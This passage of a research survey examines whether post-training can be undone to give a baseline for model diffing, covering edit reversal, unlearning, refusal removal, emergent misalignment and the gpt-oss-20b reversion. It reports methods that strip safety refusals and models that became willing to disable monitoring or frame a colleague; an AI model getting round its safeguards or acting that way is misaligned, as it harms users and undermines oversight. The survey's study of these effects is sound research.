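In both models, fine-tuning on the examples with large gradients left the model closest to its base and furthest from the assistant. This supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning can pull a model towards pretraining, but Llama remained much closer to the assistant than to the base model. Part of the movement may also come from the short answers in the data, which would weaken the assistant's tendency to write at length even without a general pull towards pretraining.

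Safety changed much more than one might expect from these distances. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama rose from 3.2% to 15.1% after training on the large-gradient examples.

Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction from the assistant's weights back to the base model's. Over all the weights, the similarity was close to zero, as it usually is between vectors with billions of coordinates, so they looked only at the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in a given part of the network. The highest average cosine similarity was then 0.276, in the last layer of Qwen, and in the middle layers it was practically zero. Halving the distance to the base would require a cosine of 0.87 over all the weights. A single gradient is not a whole training run, but these results give little reason to expect harmless fine-tuning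 to reverse the weight changes made by post-training.

### Reversing edited facts

Reversal should be easiest when the change is very small. Knowledge editing is a good test because it changes individual facts in a model without retraining it. For example, an edit might change the model's continuation of "The chancellor of Germany is" from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. ROME, a common method, makes the change by adding a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices.

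Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, undid many such edits without the original weights. The added route has to be strong to override the old fact, so it is often among the strongest in the edited matrix. The researchers deleted the strongest few routes, up to 15, and checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's. The strongest route had a similarity of 0.98 with the edit in GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, but only 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, where the edit was spread over several routes.

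At the best settings, the original answer came back for 94% of the edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in Llama-3-8B and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing an edit was easier than restoring the original answer. With 15 routes deleted, Llama gave the edited answer only 6% of the time, so in roughly one case in seven it gave neither answer. A test that only checked whether the false fact was gone would count these cases as successes, but a diff against this model would contain an artefact.

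Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, refined this approach to reverse chosen edits and leave others alone. Their method takes the strongest routes of the edited matrix, 512 of them in the larger models, and learns which entries in their directions to shrink. The original model is unavailable, so the method trains toward the output of a rough substitute, made by deleting all these routes. In the main test, they made 100 edits, reversed 50, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's next-token distribution on reworded questions about the reversed facts.

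| Model | Editing method | KL before reversal | KL after reversal | Share left | Same top token as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 2.169 | 0.103 | 5% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 2.499 | 0.498 | 20% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | AlphaEdit | 2.261 | 0.557 | 25% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 3.448 | 0.336 | 10% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 3.848 | 0.615 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 3.277 | 0.992 | 30% | 50% |

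The figures are averages of two runs, and some varied considerably between runs. Reversal removed most of the divergence in every case, but it worked best on ROME edits, which change one layer. MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread each edit over several layers, and after reversal the top token still differed from the original model's 38 to 50% of the time. Post-training changes every layer, so it is likely to be even harder to undo.

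More of the change survived on the exact prompts used to make the ROME edits than on reworded questions. On the exact prompts, Mistral's KL divergence fell from 7.211 to 1.420, which leaves about 20% of it, compared with 5% on reworded questions. The change had also been larger on the exact prompts to begin with. An investigator who doesn't know those prompts would see only the more favourable 5% figure.

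Reversal had side effects on the 50 edits that should have stayed. In Llama with ROME edits, the reversed model's top token on questions about these facts differed from the edited model's in 16% of cases. Even when the reversed model's first token matched the original's, the rest of the answer could still differ. Asked to continue a sentence about what language people in an Indian television series speak, the original GPT2-XL wrote "English, and they are all very friendly", while the reversed model wrote "English" and went on to a different sentence.

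These methods rely on conditions that don't hold for post-training. Jiang and colleagues knew which facts to reverse, and both groups could look for the edits among the strongest directions of particular matrices. In the post-trained models that He and Cao examined, the strongest directions had rotated least, so deleting them from an assistant would mostly remove what it had learned in pretraining.

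## Side effects of cheap removal in unlearning and refusal removal

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data, for example because someone has asked a company to delete their records. Retraining without that data would do this exactly, but it is usually too expensive, so developers fine-tune the finished model instead. A reverted model is a similar shortcut, since it imitates a model that never went through post-training. Unlearning researchers, though, can often train the model they are trying to imitate, at least on a small scale, and measure how the fine-tuned model differs from it.

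### The retrained reference

*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) states the standard formally. If a training procedure A turns a dataset D into a model A(D), then exact unlearning of a subset F must produce models with the same distribution as A(D without F). The standard refers to a distribution because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different models.

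*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) measured how much the reference model varies between retrainings. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to small models from five families and retrained the reference several times. In the median family, two references differed by less than 0.93 nats on nine facts in ten. (A nat is the unit of loss, log-probability and KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) An unlearned model that comes this close to the reference matches it as well as another retraining would.

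Removal should be judged against the reference because complete ignorance is often the wrong target. TOFU, a popular benchmark, consists of questions about fictional authors, and a model that never saw the deleted authors can still predict a good deal of the answers from the style of the others. That model's loss on the deleted answers is about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for unfamiliar questions. A method that raised the loss to 8 would therefore have removed too much, and a baseline that never refuses has the same problem.

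Model diffing needs a stricter standard than unlearning in one respect. Unlearning can use any retrained model as its reference, but subtracting activations requires the specific base model that post-training started from, because separately trained models may not represent features along the same directions.

### Checking the test before the model

A retrained model can expose faults in a test for forgetting. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on 1,000 records, either scientific abstracts or passages from books, and treated 200 of the records as the ones to forget. For reference, they fine-tuned the same starting model on the other 800.

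A common test compares the model's losses on the forgotten records with its losses on records it never saw. The result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten record scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two groups, which evaluators often take as evidence of forgetting.

Gulati and Wunder first ran the test on the reference. With abstracts, it gave 0.47 for both models, as it should. With books, it gave 0.12 and 0.26, probably because the unseen books came from a different collection. A model that had never trained on the records would therefore have failed the test. When they used spare books from the same collection for one of the models, the result was 0.52.

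They then judged three approximate unlearning methods on the abstracts, using the larger criterion that a single checkpoint had to satisfy all of the following:

- The AUC lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the forgotten records rises at least half as much as retraining raises it, while the loss on the other records moves by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, gets no more than 10% worse on retained or new text.

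The retrained model passed in all three runs, and no tested configuration of the approximate methods did. Some configurations passed the AUC test by badly damaging the model. One method trains the model to make the forgotten records less likely while it keeps training on the rest. At four of its seven strengths, the average AUC was close to 0.5, but perplexity on the retained records rose by a factor of 13 in the mildest case and 49 million in the worst. These results cover only one small model and one dataset, but they are a good reason not to accept a reverted model just because it has stopped refusing, since a badly damaged model doesn't refuse either.

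In one of their controls, fine-tuning on 200 new abstracts, with nothing deleted, moved the loss on the "forgotten" records 13% of the way to the retrained level. Some of the movement towards a reference during reversion can therefore come from further training of any kind.

### Pushing answers below the level of ignorance

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birth cities of 108 invented people, then had them unlearn 48. The reference model learned only the other 60. Kaleem also built models that were certain to contain the facts, by freezing the lower layers and training only the upper ones to suppress the answers. These models behaved almost indistinguishably from the reference (AUC 0.51 to 0.58), even though the activations in their frozen layers were identical to those of the model that knew the facts.

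The unlearned models could be identified from their probabilities. There is no reason for a model that was never trained on facts about a person to rate the right city as less likely than others, but every unlearned model gave it a much lower probability than the reference did. The table, which gives figures in nats, includes two published methods. NPO trains the model to give the forgotten answers lower probability, and RMU pushes its activations on the forgotten material towards a random direction.

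| Unlearned model | Fall for people no model was taught | Extra fall for forgotten people | Total below the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, lower layers frozen | 10 to 14 | 9 to 23 | 19 to 37 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 16 to 17 | 8 to 10 | 24 to 27 |
| Qwen3, lower layers frozen | 13 to 21 | 39 to 44 | 58 to 61 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10 to 15 | 13 to 32 | 23 to 46 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1 | 7 | 8 |

This overshoot would create a large artefact in a diff. The GPT-2 reference gives the right city an average log-probability of −9, and the model that learned the facts presumably gives it one near zero, so the true effect of learning is about 9 nats. With an NPO model as the baseline, the diff would show 33 or 36 nats. It would also show a rise of 16 or 17 nats for people who were in neither model's training data.

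The unlearning also didn't remove the facts entirely. In the NPO models, a linear classifier could barely find the cities in the activations (AUC 0.52 to 0.62 against the reference). But when Kaleem retrained the models on half of the forgotten people, their accuracy on the other half rose more than the reference's did. Forgotten data can sometimes still be decoded linearly after unlearning, as Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. An unlearned model can thus relearn a fact too fast, because some of it is left over, and also give the answer too little probability, which is an artefact of the unlearning.

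Yang and Yeung found too little forgetting, although Kaleem cites them as having found the same overshoot. Among models that a common test rated as adequate, the loss on reworded versions of the facts they were meant to forget was 2.8 nats below that of a model that never learned those facts. The lower loss means that these models still gave the answers a higher probability than that model did. The test used the same wordings as the unlearning, and the forgetting had not spread to other wordings.

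### Traces on unrelated prompts

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals. They used NPO or RMU to remove hazardous knowledge, then collected answers to hazardous and general-knowledge questions. The classifiers received either the text of the answers or the activations just before the logits. They were over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge, and larger models were easier to detect.

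Text alone sometimes gave little sign that a model had been through unlearning. For RMU on unrelated questions, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports 54% detection accuracy from text for the 7-billion-weight Zephyr, close to guessing, and 96% for the 34-billion-weight Yi. Accuracy from activations was generally over 90%. Chen and colleagues also found that the shift sometimes appeared in earlier layers rather than the last one. A language model that compares pairs of answers might therefore find no difference, while an activation diff at a middle layer would contain an artefact on all kinds of text.

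These classifiers distinguished unlearned models from the originals, not from retrained references. Some of the differences they detected may come from further training in general, such as the intruder dimensions that LoRA tends to add. A model fine-tuned on harmless text for the same number of steps would have been a useful control. The result therefore shows that unlearning changes much more than its target, but it doesn't show how much of that change would also appear in a retrained model.

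In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) identified which items a model had unlearned. Across 258 unlearned models and four methods, their accuracy was as high as 99%. Given snapshots from before and after unlearning, *TRACE* (2026) recovers much of the removed text itself. This is a serious privacy failure but a success for model diffing, since the removed text is the difference between the two snapshots.

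Removal can also damage abilities largely unrelated to the target. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) pushed Zephyr's activations towards a random direction, which lowered its score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 54.4% to 25.1%, about the level of guessing. Its general-knowledge score fell from 58.4% to 52.7%. Pushing the activations towards negative sentiment instead had a similar effect on both scores, but also cut the share of positive texts it recognised as positive from 91.6% to 69.4%. A diff against that model would make it look as if the original training had taught Zephyr to recognise positive texts.

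Measuring such effects once and subtracting them from later diffs may not work. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four models and found that methods with similar forgetting could differ substantially in their internal changes and collateral damage. The pattern for a given method also varied between models and between benchmarks.

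Even edits to individual facts have wider effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to describe how an edited model's answers differed from the original's, and another to test each description on new answers. On prompts about people and social groups, about 37 of 50 descriptions of a knowledge-edited model passed this test.

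### What else changes when refusals go

Removing refusals seems to have smaller side effects than unlearning on standard tests. It hardly changed the abilities of the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, and results for newer models are similar but less consistent. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, examined five pairs of assistants, each with an older and a newer release, after their weights were edited to remove refusals. Scores for general ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points.

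The output distributions varied more. Young selected edits that kept the KL divergence from the original assistant at or below 0.1 at the first token of an answer, but a low value there did not guarantee that the model had kept its abilities. Over whole sequences, the divergence ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token. An edit at the bottom of that range would add almost nothing to a logit diff, while one at the top would add small differences throughout the text.

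How much refusal remained also depended on the model. After one family of edits, the newer releases refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than their predecessors. A baseline made with the same procedure could therefore have hardly any refusal left or a lot, depending on the assistant.

Removing refusals can change more than general ability. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 assistant with copies whose refusals had been removed. Each of the four models predicted whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall, five times per share in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions. The original assistants never refused this task, so any change was a side effect.

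The edited copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words expressing doubt when asked to criticise their own predictions, though Fafuła settled on the list of words only after the run. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen.

If an investigator used the edited Gemma as the baseline, safety tuning would appear to have made the assistant more pessimistic about shares. This might be true. If the base model was as optimistic as the edited copy, the edit would have undone a real effect of post-training. The investigator could only find out by testing the base model.

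Fafuła also discarded a run because the edited Gemma came with an older chat template that garbled the instructions. A chat template is the file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Fafuła repeated the run with the original template. In a diff, the effect of the garbled instructions would have looked like an effect of removing refusals.

### Emergent misalignment

Removal that trains the model on harmful answers carries a different risk. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it endorse harmful ideologies, give manipulative advice and deceive people in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

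Fine-tuning can increase misalignment even when the training data isn't dangerous. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Its average misalignment rose from 0.03 to 0.49 on four tests, which covered common misconceptions, open-ended questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague.

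If an assistant became misaligned in this way during reversion, the diff would greatly overstate the effect of post-training. Post-training would appear to have taught a hostile base model not to sabotage its overseers. A base model can continue a text in a hostile voice, but that is different from adopting one by default.

Some of the damage could look like a successful reversion. Tagade and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times, and most of them gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. A base model has no consistent assistant identity either. A diff against one of these fine-tuned models would correctly show that post-training had created such an identity, but the identity would be missing from the baseline because fine-tuning had disrupted it, not because fine-tuning had restored the base model.

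Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 harmless examples, such as general-knowledge questions or correct medical advice, lowered its average score to between 0.05 and 0.08. Reverting a model by training it on varied plain text should therefore be less risky than training it on harmful answers, although these experiments did not test this.

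### Where the comparison with unlearning breaks down

Unlearning must remove a narrow target and leave everything else alone. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, going back to the checkpoint from before the facts were taught removed them completely but also destroyed the facts that the model was supposed to keep. Reversion aims to recover the earlier checkpoint. Losing the assistant's manner, chat format and habit of following instructions would therefore count as success in reversion, even though it would be damage in unlearning. However, someone who unlearns data has a list of what to remove, whereas an investigator with only the final snapshot doesn't know everything that post-training added.

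Many unlearning methods train a model to make certain answers less likely, with no term in the objective to stop at the level of a model that never learned them. Training on plain text has a stopping point, because the loss is lowest when the model gives each token the probability with which it occurs in that context. Reversion on plain text is therefore unlikely to push the log-probabilities of an assistant's answers tens of nats too low. It is more likely to leave the answers too probable, as in the reversed models of Huang and colleagues.

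Yang and Yeung provide some evidence that training a model towards a target works better than training it away from one. At similar levels of forgetting, methods that restored the earlier model's predictions or subtracted the learned change in weights ended 2 to 4 nats of KL divergence from the retrained reference, compared with 5 to 7 for methods that suppressed the answers. But these restoring methods use the earlier model, which the investigator lacks, and the divergence was measured on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, the models trained to restore the earlier predictions still produced the facts so often that none passed the full set of checks.

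## The attempt to turn gpt-oss-20b back into a base model

In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Jack Morris published a version of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, that he had fine-tuned to continue text instead of answering it. Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, named it gpt-oss-20b-base. It is the best-known attempt to reverse all of a model's post-training. Anyone can download it and compare it with OpenAI's release, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the original base model.

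### A small update

According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris first tried and failed to get base-like text out of the assistant with clever prompts. He then talked to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. He came away with the idea that most of what the model learned in pretraining is probably still in its weights, so a tiny low-rank update might be enough to make it behave like a base model again.

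This is a good reason to expect a small update to produce base-like text, but a weaker reason to expect it to recover the base model itself, because post-training can change a model's weights a great deal without removing its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, for example, changed the weights in so many directions that even the best possible rank-16 update would leave most of the change in place.

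Morris kept the update small and presented the text much as it would be in pretraining, so that the model would learn nothing new. This should limit artefacts, but a small update can also remove less of what post-training added.

The training text was about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The figures in the model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base* by jxm (Morris's username), imply about 24,000 samples. Even if every sample had the maximum length, they would total less than 200 million tokens, while OpenAI pretrained the model on trillions. Training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 768 chip-hours. By OpenAI's figures, pretraining took more than 200,000 chip-hours on the older H100.

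The update consists of about 60 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model's size. It changes a much larger share of the weights, because a LoRA correction affects every entry of the matrix it is added to. Morris reports updating the feed-forward blocks in three of the 24 layers. Each block consists of 32 separate networks, called experts, and the three blocks together hold about 2.4 billion weights, or 11% of the model.

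The reported figures are inconsistent. Given the model's dimensions, a rank-16 update to those three blocks would have about 22 million parameters, but the reported total is 60,162,048. A rank-32 update that also covered the attention matrices in all 24 layers would have exactly that many, so the card probably describes the update incorrectly.

The first of the three blocks is in the eighth layer. If Morris changed nothing before it, both models compute the same activations in the first seven layers, and an activation diff there is zero regardless of what post-training did. If he also changed the attention matrices, the diff could be nonzero from the first layer on. Anyone could check which weights he changed by subtracting one published set from the other.

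### What the reverted model writes

The examples that jxm published look like base model output. The model continued "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, such as who the president of Peru is. It continued a friendly greeting as a reader's comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida, and a bare web address with a string of advertising codes. None of the examples contains the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI trained into the original model.

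Some of the text is poor. A passage on why the sky is blue has stray spaces inside words, and another describes Carmen Sandiego as the player's partner, when she is the thief players chase in a series of computer games. Real web pages contain such mistakes, so the true base model might make them too. The mistakes could also be damage from post-training or from the reversion, and a handful of examples is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

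The reverted model also writes content that the original would refuse, according to VentureBeat. Morris trained it on ordinary web pages, without a special set of harmful answers, so the refusals seem to have depended largely on the model treating its input as a chat. But neither account gives a refusal rate. Real base models refuse some harmful requests, so the reverted model could refuse less often than they do, or more often.

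Morris also tried to get the model to reproduce passages from six books, and it reproduced three of them word for word. It probably learned them in pretraining, since it is unlikely to have picked them up from 20,000 web documents. This supports Schulman's premise that post-training leaves much of the pretrained knowledge in place. The result is weak evidence about the quality of the reversion, because the true base model might have managed all six, or the same three. The original assistant would need the same test, since it may also be able to reproduce them.

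### What remained of the assistant

The reverted model still reasons and answers if a user restores the original chat format. VentureBeat reports some loss of quality, but jxm only expects a loss and gives no scores. The model's ability to reason in that format is almost certainly left over from post-training, a central purpose of which was to teach it.

Morris also found that the model sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt is a typed dialogue between a human and an assistant. This is more ambiguous, because the model's knowledge extends to June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out, when the web already contained many chatbot conversations. A base model trained on them could continue such a dialogue politely without any post-training. Even the older Pythia refused every harmful request when its prompt described a helpful and polite assistant.

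Post-training teaches a model how an assistant behaves, and it also teaches the model to treat almost any input as part of a conversation with that assistant. Morris's training seems to have mostly removed this second habit. The assistant's behaviour is still there and returns when the input looks enough like a chat. So what a diff between OpenAI's model and the reverted one shows would depend heavily on the format of the text:

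| Input to both models | What the reverted model does | What the diff would mostly show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Continues the text | The original's habit of treating text as a chat |
| Typed dialogue | Sometimes answers as an assistant | Some of the assistant's behaviour, depending on the prompt |
| Original chat format | Reasons and answers, perhaps less well | Little of post-training, plus any damage from the reversion |

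The last row shows the most serious problem, because people use the released model in its chat format. If post-training gave it a hidden bias that appears only in chats, the reverted model could well have the same bias, and the diff would not show it. In Bouger and colleagues' control run, training on plain text removed none of the planted backdoors.

An investigator could still learn something from plain text. For example, the diff might show which features make the original model treat a web page as a request. Post-training causes this behavior, so a reverted model that no longer does it is a reasonable baseline for studying it.

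### "With some error"

VentureBeat reports that after questions and criticism on X, Morris clarified that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", not its weights. This is the second of the four levels of recovery, and it is enough for logit subtraction if the error is small.

The published evidence consists of sample texts and short tests, so it covers only the first level, behaviour. Outside researchers can't calculate the reverted model's KL divergence from the original base model because the base model is private. Measuring how well the reverted model predicts web pages wouldn't solve this. Training on web pages should improve those predictions, and with enough training the reverted model could predict web pages better than the base model while moving further away from it.

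Exact recovery is also out of reach. Horwitz and colleagues could recover a parent model's weights because they had several LoRA fine-tunes of it. OpenAI released only two gpt-oss models, which differ in their number of layers and experts, so they can't be fine-tunes of the same parent. OpenAI also post-trained the models with the experts' weights rounded to an average of 4.25 bits each. If the base model's weights were more precise, the rounding destroyed some of that information, and training on web pages cannot restore it.

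### A different pretraining set

Fine-tuning on web pages moves a model towards the distribution of those pages, which may differ from the distribution it learned in pretraining. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss pretraining data as text focused on STEM, coding and general knowledge. The reverted model was fine-tuned on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages, so it may assign lower probability to code and equations than the base model did.

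Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "The function returns" the base model gives a 60% probability to a continuation from a programming manual, and OpenAI's final model gives 80%. If training on web pages lowers the probability to 30% in the reverted model, post-training will appear to have raised it by 50 points, when it really raised it by 20. The investigator would have no reason to doubt the larger figure, because OpenAI's post-training did include many coding, maths and science problems.

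Hazardous biology could cause an error in the opposite direction. OpenAI filtered it out of the pretraining data, so if the web pages contained some, fine-tuning on them could give the reverted model knowledge that the base model lacked. Post-training would then seem to have suppressed this knowledge. The effect is probably small, because the fine-tuning used only about 20,000 general web documents.

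Synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, is another reason the base model may have been less like the web than Morris's target. VentureBeat notes that critics of gpt-oss suspected OpenAI had trained it heavily on such data. If much of it was in the pretraining set, the true base model would have had some habits of an AI assistant before post-training began. A reversion that removed those habits would look more successful but match the true base model less closely.

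### The missing check on a known base

Morris told VentureBeat that he would next compare the method on instruction-tuned models without reasoning training, such as Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has published the base versions of many of them, so researchers could directly measure how much a reverted model differs from its true base. No results seem to have appeared, and no one seems to have reverted another finished assistant in a similar way and checked it against its true base model.

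Good results on Qwen would still not show that the gpt-oss reversion had worked, since a model without reasoning training has less to undo. The largest recent models also cannot serve as test cases. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) notes that the latest Qwen generations have no public base models in the larger sizes. The paper also compares how well base and post-trained models predict human behaviour, which suggests a useful test. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, by an average standardised difference of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In Qwen models, this difference has grown from one generation to the next. A successful reversion should restore the base model's advantage.

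However, web pages written by people might improve such predictions on their own. To separate this effect from a real return to the base model, researchers could also train the true base model B on the same web pages. If B′ is the result, R the reverted model and f any measurement, the error in the baseline is

f(R) − f(B) = [f(R) − f(B′)] + [f(B′) − f(B)]

The first bracket is the difference that remains between the two models after the same training. It should come mostly from post-training that the reversion failed to undo, so more training might help if it is large. The second bracket is the effect of training the base model on the web pages. If that effect is large, the investigator needs different text.

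The nearest published check, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuned* (2025), tries to restore an assistant rather than a base model. It starts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which it calls the base model even though it is already an assistant, and tries to restore the model's safety after fine-tuning has made it unsafe. Because the original assistant is available, the experiment can compare its loss on each example with the restored model's. By the third restoration step, the correlation between these losses was 0.996 on harmful examples. On Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, it rose from 0.014 to 0.145 and then 0.460.

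So the match was much closer on the kind of text the restoration targeted than on ordinary instructions. A reversion that targets web pages could likewise come close to the base model on web pages but remain far from it on the chats an investigator most wants to study. Even the correlation of 0.996 doesn't show that the models give the same probabilities, because correlation ignores constant differences. If one model's loss were 2 nats higher on every example, the correlation would still be 1.

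## Tests of diffing methods with known changes and imperfect baselines

Researchers often test diffing methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known property. Most of these tests use an ideal baseline, the exact model that training started from. None of the tests described here used a reverted model as the baseline, but the results help predict which errors in a reverted model would matter.

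### How the Activation Difference Lens works

The largest of these tests is in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which introduced the Activation Difference Lens. The lens has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary pretraining text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each passage.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the baseline's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over all passages. This gives five difference vectors.
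3. Turn each vector into a list of tokens. One technique, the logit lens, treats the vector as if it were the model's final activation and computes logits from it. Another, called Patchscope, gives the model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "hello → hello". It then replaces the activation of the prompt's last token with the difference vector and records which token the model predicts next.
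4. Add a difference vector to the model's activations at every token while it answers chat prompts, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent.

The difference on any one passage depends on what the passage is about. Averaging over 10,000 passages largely cancels these effects and leaves a shift that is present in the fine-tuned model regardless of topic.

One of the test models, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers that never mentioned an animal. Patchscope still gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among its top tokens. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model with the difference vector added wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

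Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 such models, built from seven assistants with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that bakers should use frozen butter or that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban in 2022. Six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six played a guessing game in which they kept a word secret, and the last was the cat model.

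To avoid relying on their own reading of the tokens, the researchers gave the output to an AI agent, along with 20 pairs of answers, one in each pair generated with the added vector and one without. The agent could send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning was about. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5. A description needs only the rough subject to get a 2, but usually needs some of the details to get a 4.

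| Agent | Lens output | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | No | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | No | 50 | 12% | 6% |

GPT-5 Chat is a weaker model that doesn't reason before it answers. Without the lens it did much worse than GPT-5, but with the lens it did at least as well. Most of the useful information therefore seems to come from the lens rather than the agent's skill. The two agents' scores aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers ran GPT-5 five times on each model and GPT-5 Chat only once.

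Even with the lens, GPT-5 recovered a good share of the details for fewer than a third of the models. The lens helped least where the behaviour was easiest to see. Agents without it did very well on the guessing-game models, because those models openly invite the user to play.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting to the subject shared by all the documents in a narrow training set. If every document is about cakes, a model that favours cakes in all contexts will predict each one slightly better, and the set contains no documents on other subjects, where favouring cakes would increase the loss.

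They tested the idea by taking the shift out again. If δ is a difference vector, the matrix P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖² keeps only the part of an activation that lies along δ. They replaced that part with the baseline's and left the rest alone:

h′ = P h(baseline) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned)

In all three small models they tested, this clearly worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been helping there. The improvement on ordinary web text in two of the models also fits this explanation. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose activations had moved so far during fine-tuning that restoring the baseline's values along almost any direction did some harm.

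The training method mattered less than the data. Most of the 33 models were fine-tuned with LoRA, but full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA did. Removing the shift from the activations at every training step weakened the trace only modestly. Reverting a model with full fine-tuning may therefore avoid LoRA's intruder dimensions but still leave a readable trace of the reversion texts.

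### Diluting the training data

Mixing in unrelated text worked better. The false-fact models had each trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, and Minder and colleagues retrained some of them with web text added. Adding 4,000 passages, a ratio of 1 to 0.1, reduced the trace in Llama 3.2 1B to the level expected by chance. At a ratio of 1 to 1, no agent averaged a grade above 2. A few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B even at 1 to 2, the largest share of web text tested.

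Some of the fading happened because the models had learned less. Diluted training implanted the false facts less firmly in Llama, though this effect was considerably smaller in the other two models. The evidence is clearer in the models trained on harmful advice. Mixing ordinary conversations into their training data weakened the trace but left most of the misalignment in place, so a weak trace is poor evidence that a behaviour has gone.

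Finding little with the lens is also poor evidence that the model has changed little, because varied training can change a model more while leaving less for the lens to detect. The models with the most web text mixed in had trained for three times as many steps as those trained without it, which probably moved their activations further from the starting point. But replacing the shift had only about half as much effect on their predictions of the fine-tuning documents.

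### What the reversion texts would add

A set of harmful requests with compliant answers is narrow in subject and tone, much like the harmful advice that six of the test models were trained on. GPT-5 reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of those six from the lens output alone. A model reverted by fine-tuning on such a set would probably lean towards crime and danger on every kind of text.

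Diffing subtracts the baseline, so this lean would appear in the diff with its sign reversed. Post-training would seem to have pushed the assistant away from crime even when it reads a recipe or a football report. The investigator would have little reason to doubt this, since safety tuning has a similar aim. Removing a refusal direction from the weights should not leave this artefact, because it involves no training on harmful answers.

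Web pages like those used for gpt-oss-20b have no common subject, so they should leave a much fainter trace, though probably still some. When Kocher and colleagues diluted their training data, adding more pretraining text often increased the fine-tuned models' preference for pornographic and vulgar tokens relative to their baseline. They suggest this could be because web text contains a lot of such language, or because earlier training had suppressed these tokens until the broad text brought them back.

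If post-training had suppressed the vulgar tokens, their return in the reverted model is a successful reversal, and the diff correctly shows the suppression. If the web pages are coarser than the developer's pretraining data, the same difference is an artefact. Both explanations could be partly true, and measuring how much each contributes would require the base model's logits.

### A baseline that was wrong on purpose

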